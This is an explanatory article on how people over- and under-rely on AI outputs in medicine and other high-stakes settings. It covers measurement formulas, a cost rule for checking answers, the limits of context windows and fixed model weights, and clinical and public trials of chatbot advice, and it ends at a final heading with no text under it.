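# Reliance on AI outputs in high-stakes settings: over-reliance, limited context and the lack of learning from experience

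## Reliance, context windows and fixed weights: the basic concepts

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. People ask them about symptoms and medicines, use them to draft court filings, and let them carry out whole tasks in a mailbox or on a command line. Some of the output is wrong, often in wording as fluent as the rest. Research on reliance studies how people respond to such errors, especially how often they act on them. The problem is harder because a model works only from the text it is given, which may lack a fact that matters, and does not ordinarily learn from the cases it handles.

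### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on a model's output, or handing the model a task. Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong, or delegating a task that the model cannot do reliably. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition and gives the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with security holes, even when he has the expertise to do otherwise. People seldom over-rely on purpose. A common explanation is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right.

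Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong, though *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes the concept as poorly defined in the literature. A stricter definition, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) takes from earlier work, requires that the person can tell correct advice from incorrect and acts on the difference. Someone who accepts ten answers without reading them, all of which happen to be right, meets the common definition but hasn't shown the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect that the stricter one requires.

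Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later work still builds on, defines trust as the attitude of expecting that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, in this case reliance, if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system without fully trusting it. For example, a junior doctor on a night shift with nobody to ask may act on a chatbot's answer that she only half believes.

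A questionnaire about how much people trust a chatbot does not show what they did with its answers. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) cites earlier work suggesting that reported trust may be a poor guide to behavior.

### From autopilots to language models

The vocabulary of reliance comes from research on cockpits, ships and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (over-reliance) and disuse (neglect). They added a fourth term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people left working around it. Misuse leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse commonly starts with false alarms. Suppose a dangerous condition arises once in 1,000 readings, and an alarm detects it every time but also goes off on 1% of the harmless readings.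 Operators will then hear about ten false alarms for every true one and learn to ignore the alarm.

Lee and See considered both over-reliance and under-reliance on automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See argued that trust should match what the machine can do, and they called this match calibration. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. In this field, calibration also means agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right.

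Trust can match a machine's overall capability and still have poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It can also lack specificity, meaning that a person does not distinguish between the machine's functions. For example, someone might trust a chatbot as much for a drug dose as for a menu translation.

Experiments on AI advice multiplied from around 2020, mostly with systems that output a single label such as "approve the loan" or "malignant". Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, reviewed about 60 papers for Microsoft and explained why the subject had become a practical concern. Policymakers were calling for human oversight, which makes the user the last safeguard against a faulty system, and that safeguard fails when the user accepts incorrect outputs. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in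 Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, applied Lee and See's scheme to language models, whose characteristic error is the hallucination, invented content that a model presents as fact. They describe overtrust as a form of excessive reliance, which blurs the earlier distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The distinction is worth keeping because an intervention can lower people's opinion of a system without changing how they use it.

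### Measuring reliance

Most experiments use a judge-advisor set-up. The participant answers a question alone, then sees the machine's advice, then gives a final answer. Two simple measures come out of this, here as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) computes them:

*Agreement fraction* = final decisions that match the system's advice ÷ all decisions

*Switch fraction* = decisions the user changed to match the advice ÷ decisions where the user at first disagreed

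The switch fraction is the stricter of the two, because agreement also counts every case in which person and machine would have given the same answer anyway. For numerical estimates there is a third measure. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes it as the percentage weight that the judge gives to the advice:

*Weight of advice* = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |advice − initial estimate|

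A lawyer values a claim at $40,000, reads a model's estimate of $60,000 and revises her estimate to $55,000. She has moved $15,000 of the $20,000 difference, so she gave the model's advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted the model's estimate.

The main weakness of these formulas is that they don't account for whether the advice is correct. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 90 of them correctly, and a user accepts 85 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Agreement is 91%, which looks healthy, especially for a model that is right 90% of the time, but the user has accepted 60% of the wrong answers.

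The name for that figure depends on whose definition one uses. Suppose the user had first answered all 100 questions alone, and had disagreed with the model on 15 of its right answers and 6 of its wrong ones. After seeing the advice, he switched to the model's answer on 10 of the 15 and 2 of the 6. The totals are the same as before, but there are now several ways to express them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
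|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | (85 + 6) ÷ 100 | 91% |
| Switch fraction | (10 + 2) ÷ (15 + 6) | 57% |
| Under-reliance, out of all right answers | 5 ÷ 90 | 6% |
| Over-reliance, out of all wrong answers | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Over-reliance, out of wrong answers the user first disagreed with | 2 ÷ 6 | 33% |
| Over-reliance, out of all first disagreements | 2 ÷ 21 | 10% |

All three over-reliance figures have a basis in the literature. Raees and Papangelis call the 60% version the traditional view, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the 33% version, and the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix yields the 10%. The argument for counting only disagreements is that in 4 of the 6 accepted errors the user had already made the same mistake alone, so the machine did not introduce it. This is a fair point about influence, but it matters less for harm, since a patient who gets the wrong drug is no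 better off if her doctor already had the same wrong idea. Because the denominators differ, comparing two experiments requires checking which one each used.

In the example, the user would have got 81 questions right alone and gets 89 right with the model. If he had accepted every answer from the model, he would have got 90 right, but his over-reliance rate would have been 100%. So a lower rate of over-reliance is not always an improvement, if people achieve it by rejecting correct answers as well as wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) deals with this by defining reliance as the probability of following the recommendation. It then separates two kinds of loss, one from following at the wrong rate and the other from failing to tell good cases from bad, using a perfectly rational decision-maker facing the same task as the benchmark.

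All of this assumes one question, one piece of advice and one correct answer, which is rare in conversations with a language model. Users often ask because they have no answer of their own, so there is no first answer to compare with. A reply about a rash may contain five sound statements and one dangerous one, and the user may accept three of the six. A reply may also give arguments for two options and recommend neither. Over twenty exchanges, the model may affect how the user frames the problem, which a count of accepted suggestions doesn't measure. Some questions, such as whether to leave a job, have no correct answer to check against.

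Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements, including measuring how much of a model's text remains in the user's final draft, tracking reliance from turn to turn, and recording whether users verify anything. They also suggest defining over-reliance by outcomes, as relying on the model and not getting the desired result. This helps where no output is simply right or wrong, but a patient who follows correct advice and gets worse through bad luck would count as having over-relied. Where an answer can be right or wrong, as with a dose or a legal citation, the older definition is better.

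### When a check pays

Error counts treat a wrong film title like a wrong dose. To decide which answers deserve a check, a user needs four quantities: the chance *p* that the answer is wrong, the share *d* of errors that the check would catch, the loss *L* from acting on an error, and the cost *c* of checking. Without a check the expected loss is *p·L*. With one, the user pays *c* for certain and still bears the errors that slip through, which cost *p·(1 − d)·L* on average. The check is worth making when the second total is smaller than the first, and that reduces to

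*p · d · L > c*

Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, a check catches 90% of errors, an error costs $50,000 and the check costs $60 of somebody's time. Checking then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $900 for the $60 spent. If an error would cost only $20, checking saves an average of 36 cents, so it isn't worth $60. Checking breaks even when an error costs about $3,300. A setting is high-stakes, as the term is used below, when the loss from an error (*L*) is so large relative to the cost of a check (*c*) that checking pays even though the model is usually right.

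For simplicity, the rule assumes that a caught error does no further damage and that the check never leads the user to discard a right answer. In medicine *L* is not a sum of money, so the inequality gives an order of magnitude at best. The result also depends heavily on *d*. Looking up cited cases in a legal database should expose nearly every invented one, while rereading the reply for plausibility may expose almost none, because invented passages can read as well as true ones.

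Checking can stop being worthwhile as models improve. If the error rate falls to 1 in 1,000 and the other figures stay the same, a $60 check saves only $45 on average. A sensible user then stops checking, and about one answer in 1,000 causes a $50,000 loss. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors also become harder to detect as models improve, because the outputs grow more convincing, so *d* falls along with *p*. The share of wrong answers that people accept could therefore approach 100% while the total damage shrinks. In some settings, then, people accept a wrong answer because they followed a policy that was reasonable on average, not because their judgement lapsed.

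People do roughly weigh something like these quantities. Raees and Papangelis contrast an email to one's boss, where a mistake is embarrassing enough to justify some thought, with judging the mood of a tweet, where it is not. But users have to guess the value of *p*, and things that have little to do with accuracy affect their guesses.

Ibrahim and colleagues sort these influences into model, system and user factors. Model factors include human-like language, sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) and how certain the wording is. They mainly affect how correct the model seems. System factors are features of the product around the model, such as whether it displays explanations or requires an extra click before the user accepts an output. They also affect how correct the model seems, as well as how the user weighs the stakes. User factors are cognitive capacity, experience and bias,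 which affect how confident people are in their own answer and how they see the stakes. These categories overlap. For example, the look of a reply with many references depends partly on the model's training and partly on the interface, and it persuades only readers who don't open the references.

### How a model produces an answer

The chance of error also depends on how the answer comes about. In outline, the process runs as follows.

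1. Before release, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts text well; further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. The developer then fixes the weights and releases the model.
2. When a user sends a message, software splits it into tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. It places them in the context window together with the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. The window has a maximum size in tokens.
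3. Using the weights, the model computes from everything in the window a probability for each token that could come next. The software selects one, usually from among the likelier candidates.
4. The new token joins the text in the window and the computation runs again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

Models that "think" before they answer follow the same loop, but they write out their working first. Agents also follow it. They are models that use tools, such as email or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. When an agent searches the web or opens a file, the result enters the context window as more text.

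The loop that generates text includes no separate test of whether a sentence is true. Training makes true continuations likely on topics that the training text covers well, which is why models are right as often as they are. Where coverage was thin, the loop still produces a fluent sentence. Ryser and colleagues therefore treat hallucination as inherent in systems built to optimise the probability of token sequences, and they cite theoretical work according to which no model can be factually correct on all possible inputs. That argument rules out an error rate of zero but does not establish how high the rate must be, and the checking rule depends on whether it is closer to 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

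The first of the models' two limits follows from step 3. Everything in a reply comes from the weights or the window, and the facts of a particular case are almost never in the weights. Suppose a doctor pastes in a patient's latest letter, but the patient's penicillin allergy is recorded only in an older one. The weights hold a lot of information about penicillin but none about this patient's allergy. The model may ask about allergies, but if it doesn't, its recommendation will look the same as one based on the full record. A system with access to the records could fetch the older letter and add it to the window. In long sessions, the text can also outgrow the window's maximum size. The software then has to drop the earlier part or replace it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction, and any instruction lost in the process no longer has an effect.

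The second limit comes from step 1. If a user points out that a statute the model cited has been repealed, the correction becomes part of the text in the window, and the rest of the session will usually reflect it, but the weights do not change. A new session starts without the correction, so the model can cite the repealed statute again, to that user or any other. Some products save notes in a memory file and put them back into the window later, which helps if the right note is included. Continual learning would mean changing the weights from new experience without losing what the model already knew, and ordinary use does not do this. Developers do release new models, whose training may draw on earlier conversations, but users cannot count on a particular correction carrying over.

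After a supervisor explains to a trainee how she misread a chart, he can reasonably expect fewer such mistakes and check her work a little less. Correcting a model doesn't change *p* for that question in the next context window unless the correction is carried into it. Users may still start checking less, because the model's apology and corrected answer look much like a trainee's.

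## Physicians given wrong advice by a chatbot

Physicians are well placed to catch a chatbot's diagnostic mistakes, since they have the knowledge to judge a diagnosis and know how much harm a wrong one can do. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues gave physicians in Pakistan diagnostic advice from a chatbot and put errors into some of it. They describe the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which *NEJM AI* published in 2026 under a slightly different title.

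### Errors in three cases of six

All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their ordinary reference sources and could also choose to view advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the advice unaltered for 22 physicians, chosen at random. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

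*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman has drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that gets worse during the day. Her blood contains antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disorder of the link between nerve and muscle. The altered advice instead named amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the motor nerves, and cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, that the physicians had never received. This error took little effort to check, because anyone who looked for the test in the case description would have found it missing.

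Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given altered advice averaged 73.3%.

The raw gap between those averages is 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is a gap of 14.0 points, adjusted with a statistical model for other sources of variation, such as some cases being harder than others. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) is 8.3 to 19.7. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily put stronger physicians in one of them, which can make the adjusted gap larger than the raw one. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with altered advice, a raw gap of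 14.4 points and an adjusted gap of 18.3 (interval 10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If the errors did no harm on the other three, and the cases were equally hard, physicians got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the altered cases, a loss of 29 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never saw the errors. If the errors had no effect on the other 30%, the loss among those who consulted it was about 41 points. These estimates are rough, but they are closer than the averages to the effect of reading a wrong answer, which is what matters for safety. Physicians also don't seem to have simply copied the advice, since most altered cases still ended with the right diagnosis.

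The comparison group had good advice, so the trial doesn't show whether a chatbot that errs this often is worse than no chatbot. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured something close to that in a 2023 study, though their AI model analysed chest X-rays and was not a chatbot. Bihorac recounts that 457 US clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure in the study. McKnight's Senior Living reported that they were right 73.0% of the time unaided. Predictions from a standard model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3, so wrong advice can leave trained people less accurate than no advice. When the biased model also displayed explanations, the drop was 9.1 points, but the difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance.

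Qazi's team attribute the loss in their trial to automation bias, but the design doesn't establish this because nobody received the same wrong advice from a person. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which physicians read X-rays with advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. They were susceptible to wrong advice in both cases. So some of the loss in Pakistan may come from a general readiness to accept plausible advice, and a warning that AI makes mistakes would address only the part specific to AI.

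Because every participant had taken the 20-hour course, the trial doesn't show how much the course helped, only that a substantial loss remained after it. There is a more direct comparison for professional experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions, but the loss was still large. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

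Less experienced physicians may also have the most to gain from a model. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model-generated lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and biased output greatly reduced the improvement. Restricting such tools to experts is therefore not an easy solution, because experts need them least.

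### A traffic light on the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which tested a remedy. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, everyone's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The control group saw only the advice, while the other group also saw a nudge, a cue meant to change behaviour without restricting choice.

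The nudge had two parts. The first showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), to give them a realistic expectation of how often it is right. The second showed a numeric accuracy rating and a traffic light for the specific case. The researchers derived the rating from the mean of three language models from different families. According to Syfrah's copy of the trial's registry entry, the light is red when the rating is below the benchmark accuracy, orange from there to just under 100%, and green at 100%.

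If the benchmark accuracy is 90%, ratings of 100, 95 and 90 average 95 and give an orange light, while ratings of 95, 90 and 40 average 75 and give a red one. One very low rating is therefore enough for a red light, and a green light requires a rating of 100 from all three models.

The physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The evidence favours a real benefit, but a gain at the lower end of that interval would hardly justify running three extra models on every case. The 7.6 points can't be compared with the 14 lost in the first trial to estimate how much of the damage the nudge undid, because the second trial had different physicians, a different model and no group with error-free advice. Everyone in the treatment group saw both parts of the nudge, so the trial doesn't show which part helped. The score averages sound and altered cases,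 so the 7.6 points are a net effect, which could include some losses from physicians rejecting correct advice.

A bigger doubt is that the researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use the errors come from a model, and models that learned from similar text can share them. If each of three models misses 10% of errors, all three miss the same error once in 1,000 if their misses are independent, and once in 10 if their misses coincide completely. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a paper on consensus among medical language models, is named for this kind of failure.

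The same problem would occur if the context window were missing a fact, such as a patient's allergy, because the models that rate ChatGPT's answer would lack it too. A green light would then be worse than no light, since it would give the physician a reason to stop checking.

Red lights can have the false-alarm problem that Parasuraman and Riley described. Suppose a light turns red for 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half the answers were wrong, as in the trial, nine in ten red lights would mark a real error, but if only 2% were wrong, about one in six would.

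### Correct advice that physicians did not use

Physicians also lose accuracy by ignoring a model that is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence, from a trial of 50 US physicians in late 2023. They had an hour for up to six cases drawn from real patients. All of them could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points with an interval from −4 to 8. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%.

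Andrew Parsons, one of the trial's authors, told UVA Health the team was surprised that "adding a human physician to the mix actually reduced diagnostic accuracy". All 22 physicians whose chat logs survived had used the tool. The obvious interpretation is that the physicians relied too little on its answers.

There are other explanations, though. The researchers refined their prompt over several rounds, while the physicians got no training in prompting, so many of them may never have seen an answer that would have scored 92%. The scoring grid also rewards completeness, with points for each finding for and against three possible diagnoses, which favors a model that can fill in every box in seconds. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the group without it, but this estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 30, because it rests on three runs of the model. The physicians also did not record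 an answer before consulting GPT-4, so nobody can count how often they rejected good advice.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which access to a model helped physicians, but physicians with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone. In one, on decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it. In the other, by Everett and colleagues (2026), physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came first or second.

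Counting both kinds of error requires a judge-advisor set-up. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used one with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before a language model answers with citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. In this study, the system made the errors itself rather than the researchers planting them. CORA was wrong on roughly one in eight of the questions that three physicians rated.

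In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. Physicians adopted the correct answer in 110 of these and failed to in 61. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and physicians gave up the right answer in 17. The two failure rates are almost identical, at 36% and 35%. But because CORA was usually right, physicians missed more than three times as many correct answers through under-reliance as through over-reliance. Making these physicians more sceptical of all CORA's advice could easily have lowered their accuracy.

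The physicians needed a better way to tell correct advice from wrong advice, and citations did not reliably provide it. The physicians judged for themselves whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When they thought at least one source did, they adopted correct advice in 77% of the relevant cases, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But their resistance to wrong advice was only 35% when they saw support, with 15 of 23 right answers abandoned, compared with 92% when they saw none. The sample of 23 decisions is small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. Physicians who were already inclined to believe the answer may also have read its sources more generously. Still, the result is a warning about *d*, the share of errors that a check catches, because a physician can read a source and become more confident in a wrong answer.

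### Outcomes that contradicted the AI

In these experiments physicians never found out whether they were right. In practice they see which patients recover, and might learn from this when to distrust a tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. The AI was a fictitious classifier, not a chatbot, and it labelled each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug for an invented disease.

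Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 with each label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. Patients with either label had the same chance of recovery. The drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and did not work at all in the second. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the percentage of patients who recovered with the drug minus the percentage who recovered without it.

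| | Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 1, "lowly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

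The physicians followed the AI's labels and then judged the drug more effective where the label indicated it would be. Only the first experiment, which included 105 of the 223 physicians, asked how reliable the AI's classification had been. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, above the neutral midpoint. Physicians who rated the AI as less reliable did not follow its labels significantly less, so reported trust was again a poor guide to reliance.

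Part of the reason may be that the physicians' own treatment choices skewed the evidence they saw. In the first experiment they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving about three untreated for comparison. They also saw about 19 treated patients recover in that group and only 12 in the other, because they had treated fewer patients there. Anyone who counted recoveries without dividing by the number treated would have concluded that the label was right.

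The first experiment is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it looks. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone often produces a 14-point gap in recovery rates, so a physician who initially believed the labels had no decisive reason to stop believing them. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the system may have been sensible, because the disease was unfamiliar and participants had not been told whether the system was validated or experimental. They also did not independently verify that the participants, who were recruited online, were doctors.

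In the second experiment, physicians gave a useless drug ratings of 67.6 and 47.2, which neither noise nor the labels can easily explain. The higher rating is close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so some physicians may have misread the scale. But a doctor who confuses the recovery rate with the drug's effect would make the same mistake in a clinic. If neither the physician nor a model with fixed weights learns from the outcomes, a wrong classification can persist no matter how many patients are treated.

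### From written cases to patients

The planted errors in the Pakistani trials were far more frequent than the errors of a good tool in use. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that, in a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. If physicians lost 29 points on each case where the AI was wrong and lost nothing on the rest, a 2.3% error rate would lower their average by only 0.7 points, and the help from right answers could easily outweigh that. The 14-point loss is therefore not an estimate of how chatbots affect diagnosis overall.

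However, the loss per error could be larger in practice. People who see a wrong answer in every second case may notice that something is off, while someone who has just seen 40 right answers in a row has less reason to check. Dratsch and colleagues made their first ten suggestions correct to build up the system's credibility, and accuracy then fell steeply.

With 44 participants, the first trial was large enough to show a loss, since its confidence interval excludes zero by a wide margin. The size of the loss is less certain because it depends on the errors planted in three cases, and subtler or cruder errors might have doubled or halved it. The confidence interval reflects variation in the data collected and doesn't account for the choice of errors. The results also come from one country and one course, so they may not apply to physicians with different training or workloads.

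The timing of the advice could also change the figures. Physicians in Chanda's study had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, while those in Pakistan could open the advice at any time. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians, like laypeople, deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. In a clinic where the chatbot's answer is already on the screen, resistance to wrong advice may therefore be lower than the 65% that Chanda and colleagues measured.

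Written cases give physicians fewer chances to catch an error than a clinic does. In a clinic, a physician who reads about a suspicious electromyogram can look for it in the record, order a new one or examine the patient again. For this reason, the trials probably overstate how many errors would get through. But the people who wrote the cases also chose the relevant facts and put them all on the page. In a clinic, the chatbot may not have those facts, which makes errors more likely and harder to see.

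These experiments measured wrong answers but not harm, because none of them followed patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations, in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. These results suggest that physicians were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but they are much weaker evidence about rare errors, because a few wrong diagnoses accepted from a chatbot would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

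## Members of the public asking a chatbot about symptoms

The physicians in those trials worked from case descriptions in which someone with medical training had already chosen the relevant facts. A person who asks a chatbot about her own stomach pain has to choose the facts, often without knowing which ones matter. ChatGPT alone receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

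Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK to test whether a chatbot helps people who ask it about symptoms. *Nature Medicine* published the study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in February 2026.

### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The scenarios included extra detail, so participants had to work out what was relevant. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering, and their combined lists became the answer key.

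Participants imagined that they were the patient and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that led to their choice. Three groups used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, for most people a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses, at most two per person. The conditions in a response were marked correct if at least one of them was in the key.

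The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full text of a scenario, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Science News reports that the control group did so in more than 40% of cases.

For safety, choosing the right level of care matters more than naming the condition. Someone who goes to hospital with a brain haemorrhage has done the right thing even if she thinks she has meningitis. The chatbots made no detectable difference to this choice. Their users chose the right level in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, and people in all four groups tended to choose too little care. Even with the full scenario, the models were right only 56.3% of the time, so a user who passed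 on every fact and followed every recommendation would still often have chosen the wrong level of care.

The participants were not ill, which Ethan Goh of Stanford University raised as a limitation in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Someone in real pain has more reason to describe it fully than a volunteer paid £2.25, and can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover. But the volunteers had a clear written account of their symptoms, while real patients may be frightened or may not have noticed a symptom. It's hard to say which effect is larger. The control group had the same scenarios and pay, so neither the scenarios nor the pay explains why it did better, unless describing a case to a chatbot takes more effort than searching for it.

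### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, so we can see where the loss occurred. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation between model and user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
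| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when a conversation replaced the full scenario. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer.

Much of the loss in conversation came from what users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 of the opening messages contained only part of the necessary information. Users mentioned further symptoms later in 7 of those 16 conversations, sometimes because the model asked, but not in the other 9. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

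*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's vague worry and a usable clinical description "the preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot with a poor history therefore lacks information that is usually enough to reach the diagnosis.

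Small differences in how two participants described the haemorrhage scenario led GPT-4o to give very different advice. Both reported a very bad headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. One called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room, fluids and painkillers. The other reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised going to the emergency room because of a possible brain haemorrhage or meningitis.

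Bean and colleagues point out that only one of the two users mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign of a haemorrhage. The scenario included this detail for both users, and the one who left it out presumably did not know that it mattered. Press accounts are therefore only partly fair in presenting this pair as evidence that chatbots react erratically to small changes in wording.

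Still, the shorter description included a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and a doctor who heard those two symptoms would have asked how the headache began. GPT-4o's reply didn't include that question. Chance may also have contributed, because the software selects each token partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. With one conversation per wording, nobody can separate the effect of the word "suddenly" from chance.

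The models made some errors even when the user had given enough information. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave a participant in Britain a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

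The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from what the model had mentioned. Some correct conditions would be lost at this stage anyway, because anyone who shortens a list will sometimes drop the right one. The scoring may also slightly favor the models, because a model that lists several conditions has more chances of a match than a person who names one. The loss is still large even allowing for both effects, since at most about half of the conversations that contained a relevant condition ended with the user naming one.

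The control group may have done better because a web page about a condition lists its typical symptoms, so a reader can recognise one she would never have thought to mention. A chatbot user gets this help only if the model's replies include questions about such symptoms or an unprompted list of them. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### Why over-reliance explains only part of it

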